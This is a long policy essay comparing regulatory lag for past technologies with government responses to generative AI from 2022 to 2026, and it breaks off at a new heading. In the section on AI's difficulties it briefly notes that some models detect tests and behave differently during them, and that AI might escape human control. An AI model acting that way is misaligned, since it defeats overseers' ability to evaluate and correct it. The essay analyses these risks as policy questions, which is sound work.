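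In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and had checked the mixture's flavour and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

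A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a section that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. President Roosevelt signed the new Act in June 1938. The main check now came before a drug was sold instead of after, so officials no longer had to find dangerous drugs already on the shelves.

The new system faced its best-known test in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States. Several of the American cases resulted from a gap in the 1938 Act, which had let the company give pills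 to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use.

The existing law had mostly worked, but the scandal led to a stronger one. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill meant largely to lower drug prices, which also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. Congress dropped the price measures and passed the effectiveness requirement in October 1962. The new law also made companies wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Reviewers examined about 3,400 products sold under the earlier law and eventually judged roughly 1,000 ineffective.

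Scholars still dispute whether the 1962 law did more good than harm. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and that patients lost more from going without new treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter shows that the agency's reviewers were already judging drugs' effectiveness in the 1950s. If he is right, Congress partly wrote an existing practice into law, and a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 misstates the law's effect.

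### Cars

Riding in a car in the 1920s was about as dangerous as riding on the steamboats that had alarmed Congress. Langlois and colleagues estimate that boiler explosions on the western rivers killed 0.08 people per million person-miles in 1851. They also cite National Safety Council figures showing that cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in 1923–1927. The comparison is rough because the units differ and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and sinkings. Yet Congress did not regulate car design for another four decades.

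The harm from cars was visible. A car killed a New York pedestrian in 1899, three years after American companies began selling cars, and the millionth American died on the roads in 1951. States responded quickly, starting with Connecticut's speed limit in 1901, and later added driving licences and traffic signals. Nearly all these rules concerned drivers and roads. Manufacturers encouraged the view that accidents were the driver's fault, and most safety campaigners shared it.

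In the 1940s and 1950s, crash researchers found that much of the injury came from a "second collision", when the body hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen, so a better-designed car could save people even if drivers kept making mistakes. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made this argument famous in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Two federal safety Acts became law in September 1966. The first federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968 and required seat belts, collapsible steering columns and safer windscreens.

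American traffic deaths peaked in the early 1970s at about 55,000 a year. In 2023 they were about 41,000, although Americans drove roughly three and a half times as far as in 1966. The rate per mile shows the change more clearly:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–1927 | 18.2 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 1.3 |

The rate had already fallen by 70% before the federal standards took effect, so the standards cannot explain the whole decline. But it fell by only 8% in the decade to 1967 and by 39% in the next, which suggests that the Acts helped, though the oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour may also have contributed in that second decade.

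Economists and engineers have long argued about whether car safety standards save lives. Peltzman claimed in 1975 that the standards had not reduced the death rate, because people in safer cars drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some sign of this effect but still a clear net saving of lives. The US road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. That estimate rests mainly on how likely people are to survive a crash, so it could miss extra crashes caused by less careful driving.

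Seat belts also show how much a standard can depend on other rules. In the early 1980s most cars had belts, but only about one American in seven wore them. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them. Other states followed, and use eventually rose to about 90%. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans thought the United States had concentrated on vehicles at the expense of drivers' behaviour. Between 1979 and 2002 its road deaths fell by about 16%, while those in Britain, Canada and Australia fell by around half. The federal standards very probably saved many lives, but Peltzman and Evans are right that safer cars explain only part of the fall in deaths.

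### Recombinant DNA

Rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, came before any known injury. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first such molecules in 1972. A year later, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

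In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined bacterial DNA to genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to match precautions to risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

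The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. For riskier work they also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Private companies had no such grants, but most chose to follow the guidelines, partly to avoid a federal law. As work continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards.

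Nobody can show how much harm this prevented, because the feared infections might never have happened. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm a mistake. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists kept control by defining the problem as laboratory safety, which left out biological weapons and the social uses of genetic engineering. Much of the speed came from that narrow definition, because biologists could settle questions about containment among themselves.

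### Two shorter cases: IVF and CFCs

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. The main concern was the morality of what researchers might do with human embryos. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Parliament did not legislate until 1990. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that oversaw research and inspected clinics from 1985.

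The delay also changed the outcome, because a faster Parliament would probably have banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, which failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for five years, and in 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research under licence.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, went on sale around 1930 and seemed ideal because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

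The Montreal Protocol originally required countries only to halve production of CFCs, which was not enough. But it provided for regular scientific reviews, and within five years governments had tightened it to require a full phase-out. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

Explanations for this success differ. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits diplomacy and a willingness to act before the science was certain. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to expert assessments, which narrowed what governments could plausibly dispute. Others point to DuPont, the largest producer, which stopped opposing international controls in 1986 and was well placed to sell substitutes. These explanations are mostly compatible, though the last suggests that the treaty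 would have been much harder to reach if substitutes had been expensive.

### What the faster cases had in common

In the table below, a rule "worked" if authorities applied it and there is reasonable evidence that it reduced the harm. For recombinant DNA and IVF, where the harm was potential or moral, "worked" means only that researchers and clinics followed the rule.

| Technology | First use | First recognised harm | First rule | First rule that worked | Years from harm to working rule |
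|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 (federal) | 1852 | 36 |
| Medicines (US) | before 1800 | by 1879 | 1906 | 1938 | about 59 |
| Cars (US) | 1896 | 1899 | 1901 (state) | 1966 | 67 |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1972 | 1973 (possible harm) | 1974 (voluntary) | 1976 | 3 |
| IVF (Britain) | 1978 | 1978 (moral concern) | 1985 (voluntary) | 1990 | 12 |
| CFCs (worldwide) | about 1930 | 1974 | 1978 (US) | 1987 | 13 |

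Several dates are open to argument. For medicines, 1879 is the year of the first general bill in Congress, but people knew about dangerous remedies long before then. For cars, 1966 is the date for rules on the vehicle itself, although early traffic laws must have prevented some deaths. Counting from first use would make CFCs one of the slowest cases, at 57 years, because scientists took 44 years to notice the problem.

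The three quickest cases are also the three most recent. Governments in the 1970s had far more scientists and regulators than Congress had in 1838, so institutions in general may have become faster. But regulating IVF and CFCs still took more than a decade each.

The table gives little support to the common idea that visible, countable harm brings quick action. Steamboat and car deaths were the easiest harms to see and count, and both took decades to bring under control. Counting helped more later. Inspectors' reports showed which steamboat rules needed changing, and governments learned from ozone measurements that the first CFC cuts were too small.

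Agreement among experts fits these cases better. Congress could not write a good boiler law while engineers disagreed about why boilers burst, and car makers escaped regulation while most experts blamed drivers for crashes. The scientists at Asilomar did not agree on how dangerous their work was, but they agreed on precautions. Even so, expert agreement was not enough. In 1840 a Senate committee recommended many of the technical rules that Congress did not adopt until the 1852 Act.

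Having few producers and an existing public body also helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and most American gene-splicing laboratories depended on the NIH for money. By contrast, American factories had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and no national inspectorate. But a few large producers can also organise against a rule, as the American car makers did for years. Leaded petrol had very few manufacturers, yet it lasted for decades. An existing body also needs the right powers. The FDA and its predecessor had enforced the 1906 Act for three decades but could not require a safety test.

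### How much depended on disasters

Disasters played the largest role in the boiler and drug laws. The *Moselle*, the explosions of 1852, the Brockton factory, the sulfanilamide deaths and thalidomide each came shortly before a new law or code. A book and a corporate scandal, rather than any single accident, prompted car safety laws. Rules for IVF and recombinant DNA came without a disaster. For CFCs, the role of the ozone hole is disputed. It certainly increased public concern, but Benedick says negotiators did not rely on it.

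Legislators rarely learned anything new from a disaster. Disasters usually broke a deadlock over an existing bill, so the quality of the law depended on which bill was ready. In 1838 that was a weak Senate bill from January, and the resulting law was replaced only after 14 years and many more deaths. The sulfanilamide case is the main exception, because legislators added the requirement to show safety before sale in response to the deaths in that case.

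Rules made in response to disasters also tend to address harms that kill many people at once. In 1880, boiler explosions killed 259 Americans in 170 accidents, an average of about 1.5 deaths each, and no national code followed for another 35 years. The Brockton explosion killed less than a quarter as many people, but all in one building on one morning, and Massachusetts had new boiler rules within a few years.

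## When did institutions fail to catch up, and is AI a harder case?

Effective rules for boilers, medicines and cars came late. Other technologies did far more damage before anyone controlled them. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century. Congress freed credit derivatives from regulation eight years before they helped cause a financial crisis. It has still not passed a general privacy law. Somebody gave a clear early warning in each case, so lack of time is only part of the explanation.

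### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. Its dangers showed almost at once. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80% of the poisoned workers had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). The government held a hearing that May, and production resumed after a brief pause.

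For the next 50 years the oil and lead industries defeated every attempt to limit lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe how they did it. The lead industry paid for most of the research on lead and health and could restrict what its scientists published, so most studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first American rule, so they are not neutral, but the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner drew similar conclusions from company documents.

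The two men were new recruits at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in 1970, and got the job mainly because nobody else was free. After they proposed a limit in 1972, a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that children needed lead to grow. Opponents said the rule could close up to 50 refineries, but only one small refinery closed. In October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide, and the EPA issued the rule on 6 December. The campaign against lead also had some luck, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits, so the EPA was already requiring lead-free petrol for those cars.

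Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by UNEP, the United Nations environment agency. UNEP says the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though it led the campaign and has an interest in a high figure. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had raised blood lead as young children, and that lead exposure lowered the population's IQ by an average of 2.6 points per person. The estimates are based on blood tests of 11,616 children since 1976, with earlier levels inferred from petrol sales. They include lead from paint and other sources, but petrol was the largest source for most of the period.

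### Credit derivatives

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Swaps are derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or the price of wheat. Until the early 1990s, US law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the agency exempted many privately negotiated contracts. Large losses followed, and in 1994 Congress's audit office warned of risks to the whole financial system.

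In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether the private derivatives market, whose contracts had a face value of $29 trillion, needed more rules. According to *Lessons Learned?*, a case study, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve objected within hours. Born (2011) recounts the events that followed in *Deregulation*. In September a hedge fund with less than $5 billion of capital nearly defaulted on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organise a rescue. A few weeks later Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from regulating the market. In December 2000 it removed the agency's authority over the market altogether and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied.

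By June 2008 the market had grown more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion, though far less was at risk because many contracts cancelled each other out. The insurance company AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on risky mortgage securities without setting aside reserves, and the government committed more than $180 billion to save it. Estimates of the output lost in the wider crisis range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion, according to GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013). The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 brought most swaps back under regulation. GAO found experts divided on whether the Act would make another crisis less likely.

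They also disagree about how much deregulation was to blame. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official panel that reported in 2011, called the crisis avoidable. It denied that regulators had lacked power and wrote that in many areas "they chose not to use it". Three of its Republican members dissented and blamed global economic forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. Born sat on the panel and voted for its report, so its support for her earlier warning is not fully independent. She only asked questions in her 1998 notice, and nobody knows whether the eventual rules would have restrained AIG. But almost any reserve requirement would have prevented AIG from selling so many swaps so cheaply.

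### Social media and personal data

In May 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a law on online privacy. Congress has passed narrower laws, including one on children's data in 1998, but no comprehensive one. Meanwhile, social media companies and data brokers built businesses on personal information. In 2018 Facebook admitted that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on up to 87 million users. The next year the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, so existing law had some force, but the FTC used it only after the violations.

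A bipartisan federal privacy bill in 2022 never reached a vote of the full House, and another failed in 2024. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, but by September one privacy expert called the chance of any such law passing that year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). The main dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. About 22 states had their own by June (*US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, 2026), and businesses want a single standard. Hawaii's consumer protection office objects that the SECURE Data Act would stop states from strengthening their laws as technology changes (Maui Now, *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026).

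No one has a credible total for the harm, because most people lose a little privacy at a time and platforms hold much of the data that researchers would need to study other effects, such as those on teenagers' mental health. Earlier failures to regulate may also make AI policy harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow an idea from software, where shortcuts make every later change more difficult. AI companies train models on data from the web, social media and brokers, so a legislature that now wants to regulate AI also has to deal with the questions it avoided earlier.

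### Slow or unwilling?

| | Leaded petrol (US) | Credit derivatives (US) | Online privacy (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1925 | 1994 | 2000 |
| First general federal rule after it | 1973 | 2010 | None by December 2026 |
| Gap | 48 years | 16 years | 26 years so far |
| Who held the evidence | Lead industry | Derivatives dealers | Platforms and data brokers |

The harm from lead was gradual and spread across the whole population, as is the harm from lost privacy. The danger from swaps stayed hidden in private contracts until 2008. Those who profited were few and well organised. The financial industry, for example, spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis.

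A slow institution needs more staff, simpler procedures or better information. An institution that does not want to act will not use these, so the useful remedies are research that the industry does not control, limits on lobbying, and courts that can impose deadlines.

One way to tell the difference is to look at how fast the same institution moved when it wanted to. Congress chose to stop Born within six months of her notice on derivatives, and a faster legislature would only have stopped her sooner. Leaded petrol is a mixed case. Before 1970, institutional capacity was lacking because no federal agency had clear authority over environmental health. But by late 1973 the EPA had been working on its rule for two years, and when a court ordered a decision, the agency made one in 39 days. On privacy, many members of both parties say they want a law but prefer no law to the other side's version.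 More staff or independent research would not settle that disagreement.

Unwillingness to regulate can also be sincere. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, believed that professional traders would police one another, and many economists agreed with him. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the SECURE Data Act, said of American policy, "We're competing with China to innovate." People who hold such views about AI think restraint in regulating it is good policy, so calling them slow overlooks their disagreement with those who want more regulation.

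### What the successes leave out

The cases in which institutions caught up are a biased sample. If one technology in ten were dangerous enough to destroy any society that adopted it, historians would still find only technologies that their own societies had survived. Steamboat explosions killed thousands of people, but engineers and legislators were still there to study the wrecks and write a better law. A long run of such recoveries is therefore weak evidence of how common unrecoverable disasters are. The bias does not show that AI is one of the dangerous technologies, and people also forget most false alarms, which biases the record in the other direction.

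Judging institutions only by whether they eventually caught up also leaves out the harm done in the meantime. Leaded petrol is a success by that standard, since the share of young American children with high blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000, as Bridbord and Hanson note. But McFarland and colleagues estimate that Americans born in 1966–1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead exposure. They were between three and seven years old when the EPA issued its rule on leaded petrol, and later rules could not undo the damage.

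### Five ways in which AI might be harder

People usually mention speed first as the difference between AI and earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations adopt AI slowly, whatever it can do. Leaded petrol suggests a less comforting reply, that slow change doesn't guarantee good rules either. The additive barely changed for 50 years, and regulators still failed. Speed mainly makes each year of delay more harmful.

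AI is also unusually general. Hospitals, banks and armies can use the same model, and no single regulator covers them all. Electricity was just as general, and governments managed it with wiring codes, factory inspections and appliance standards instead of a single law. This approach suits most harms, but it is weaker when a fault in one model affects thousands of products, because each regulator may see only a few of the failures. Financial regulators had a similar problem in 2008. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives posed to others.

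Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, but regulators have dealt with opaque technologies before. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and drug regulators rely more on trials than on explanations. Trials of AI are less reliable because some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Anthropic's right to redact METR's report on its research resembles the lead industry's control over publication, but it is milder because METR's staff did see the evidence.

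An inspector who tested a boiler could expect it to be much the same a month later, but an AI company can change how its model behaves overnight. This can help regulators, since a company can correct a fault for every user in a day, while a carmaker has to recall each car. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get a set of future changes approved in advance. Neither approach works for models that anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

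The most serious claim is that some AI harms would be too large to learn from. If AI helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or escaped human control, a better rule afterwards would be little use. Sceptics answer that these scenarios are speculative and that rules based on guesses often target the wrong harm. They can add that trial and error is not the only way to learn. Biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA before anyone fell ill, and governments have avoided nuclear war for eighty years with the help of treaties, inspections and lessons from near misses. But AI models are harder to track than the rare materials in nuclear bombs, which inspectors can count, because models are files that people can copy. The nuclear record is also subject to the bias described above, because reports like this one would probably not be written if the Cuban missile crisis had led to nuclear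 war in 1962.

### A century in a decade

Speed and unrecoverable harm are more worrying together than apart. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) show why with a thought experiment that squeezes all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925–2025 into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

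If everything sped up equally, people would think and negotiate ten times faster too, and history would take the same course. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse equate this with technology advancing at its normal rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They think that advanced AI will probably bring about such a decade unless people agree to slow it down. Their argument has four premises:

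1. AI systems become able, collectively, to do as much research as all human researchers.
2. AI's research effort then keeps growing quickly. In early 2025 they put its growth at 25-fold a year or more, against about 4% for human researchers.
3. Extra research effort produces much faster technological progress.
4. People and institutions do not speed up to match.

To link research effort with progress, they use a standard economic model:

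growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the −2.4 for discoveries becoming harder once the easy ones are made. Raising the growth rate tenfold immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. To keep it there, research effort must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, which makes the total increase roughly 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold, which is a thousand times the requirement.

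That margin depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote they try a more pessimistic version, in which researchers soon run out of work to do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then speeds up progress only a little more than tenfold, even before discoveries get harder, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Sceptics who think experiments are the real constraint would start from something like this version, since a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond however many AI researchers are available.

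MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress does not depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, software and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lagged. This reply answers the objection to their calculation but weakens their conclusion about institutions, because a century's worth of new mathematics would require far less of legislators than a century's worth of new weapons.

The economist Philippe Aghion expects much less growth. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, he estimates that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, compared with 0.8 for information technology and 1.3 for electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model starts from productivity growth of 1.25% a year, so a century of progress in a decade would add roughly 11 points a year, about 16 times Aghion's figure. But Aghion extrapolated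 from earlier technologies, which assumes that AI will resemble them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that it will. Recent forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 make MacAskill and Moorhouse's first premise more plausible now than when they wrote, but offer little evidence about how fast laboratories and factories could use the results.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, even routine procedures become serious delays. They point out that American regulators met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times faster, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months. A law that took as long as the EU AI Act, about 39 months, would arrive after more than 32 years' worth of change at today's pace, roughly the time between the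 first website and ChatGPT. If progress only doubled in speed, the same law would arrive after six and a half years' worth of change, a delay that legislatures have often coped with.

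## How fast did governments pass laws on generative AI from 2022 to 2026?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Italian, Chinese and US officials had issued binding orders on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Legislatures took longer, and the US Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law. The table shows how many months after ChatGPT's release each government adopted its final text and the main duties took effect.

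| Response | Who acted | Months to adoption | Months to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT (March 2023) | Data protection authority | 4 | 4 |
| China's interim measures (July 2023) | Seven government agencies | 7 | 8.5 |
| US executive order (October 2023) | President | 11 | 11 (revoked after 26) |
| EU AI Act (July 2024) | Parliament and national governments | 19 | 32 (general-purpose models) |
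| South Korea's AI Basic Act (December 2024) | Legislature | 25 | 38 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (May 2025) | Legislature | 30 | 33 |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | State legislature | 34 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | State legislature | 37 | 49 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | State legislature | about 44 | 49 |
| Comprehensive US federal law | Congress | none after 48 | none |

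A regulator, a group of agencies and a president acted fastest. None needed a vote in a legislature, because earlier laws had already given them the powers. Italy's authority used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), China's agencies relied on cybersecurity and data laws, and President Biden drew partly on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Italian authority acted in four months, but that does not include the time needed to create its powers. The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application.

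The Italian order accused OpenAI of training on personal data without a legal basis, not telling people about it and having no age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a form for objections and an age question. The case clearly illustrates Dickinson's argument that general law already covers most new technology. But the authority's powers under the GDPR were limited to privacy, so it could not investigate whether a chatbot could help someone attack a power station.

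### The EU changed its bill halfway through

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by how it is used. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put duties on companies whose systems had "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among the high-risk uses. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no particular use until somebody gives it one.

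Verfassungsblog blames the gap on a failure to anticipate large language models, although OpenAI had launched GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, ten months before the proposal. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, suggested a provision that would have left general-purpose AI mostly unregulated. Later chairs were stricter, and the Council's agreed position would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details afterwards. Ministers adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had negotiated it before the release.

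The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it had time to react. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that put separate duties on the makers of "foundation models", its name for general-purpose models. The makers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks and, if their models generated content, publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

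Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against the rules. The talks nearly failed over this point. Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks over three days.

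ChatGPT appeared about 19 months after the Act was proposed and about 19 months before its publication on 12 July 2024, so the 19 months in the table leave out half of the work. Still, adding a contested chapter to a bill in a year is quick by EU standards. The EU could do so only because the bill was unfinished, so the delay made the law more up to date. Had the EU passed the Act in 2022, it would have needed a new proposal from the Commission to amend it.

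### What the added chapter requires

The compromise sets two levels of duties. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

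Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). If one Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach that threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

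Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, and a threshold based on it dates quickly. Probably only a few models were above the threshold when the negotiators reached their deal, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The drafters had expected something like this, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act.

The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, the Act will not fully apply until August 2028, more than seven years after it was proposed, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

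### China already had half the rules

China's agencies published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version came into force four months later. The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. Companies must use lawfully obtained training data, label AI-generated images and videos, and keep out content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator.

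Few of these tools were new. China had set up its register of algorithms under rules that took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation systems, the software that picks which videos or news stories people see. A second set of rules, dated 25 November 2022, covered deepfakes and other "deep synthesis" and already included labelling and identity checks. ChatGPT was released five days later. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment showed how officials reused such tools from one regulation to the next.

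Chinese agencies can issue measures like these without a vote in the legislature. They do consult, though, and companies and academics won real changes in 2023. The April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model could honestly do. The final text requires "effective measures" to improve the data's quality, and it exempts research and internal use. China could move quickly partly because the main aim was to control what the public reads, and it already had regulators and censors for that. The measures would be a poor model for a country that wanted its courts or voters to be able to challenge such rules.

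Passing a broad AI law has been as hard in China as elsewhere. China's cabinet put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. The government kept issuing narrower rules, including detailed labelling requirements that took effect in September 2025. On 3 November 2026, three years after the draft law first appeared on the cabinet's plans, the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026).

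### Washington's order lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, most with deadlines. It also required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to report this to the government and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require regular reporting, but had not finished it by 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order.

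The Trump administration's own measures have also changed quickly. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic models and rescinded them the same month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that officials were choosing company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A later order, 14409, set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the review was supposed to work, and a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the government's recent responses to new models "haphazard". These critics all belong to the opposition, but export controls rescinded within a month are hard to defend as settled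 policy.

Collingridge recommended reversible decisions so that governments could change course when they learned something. Biden's order was revoked because of an election, rather than because the government had learned something.

### States legislate, and Washington objects

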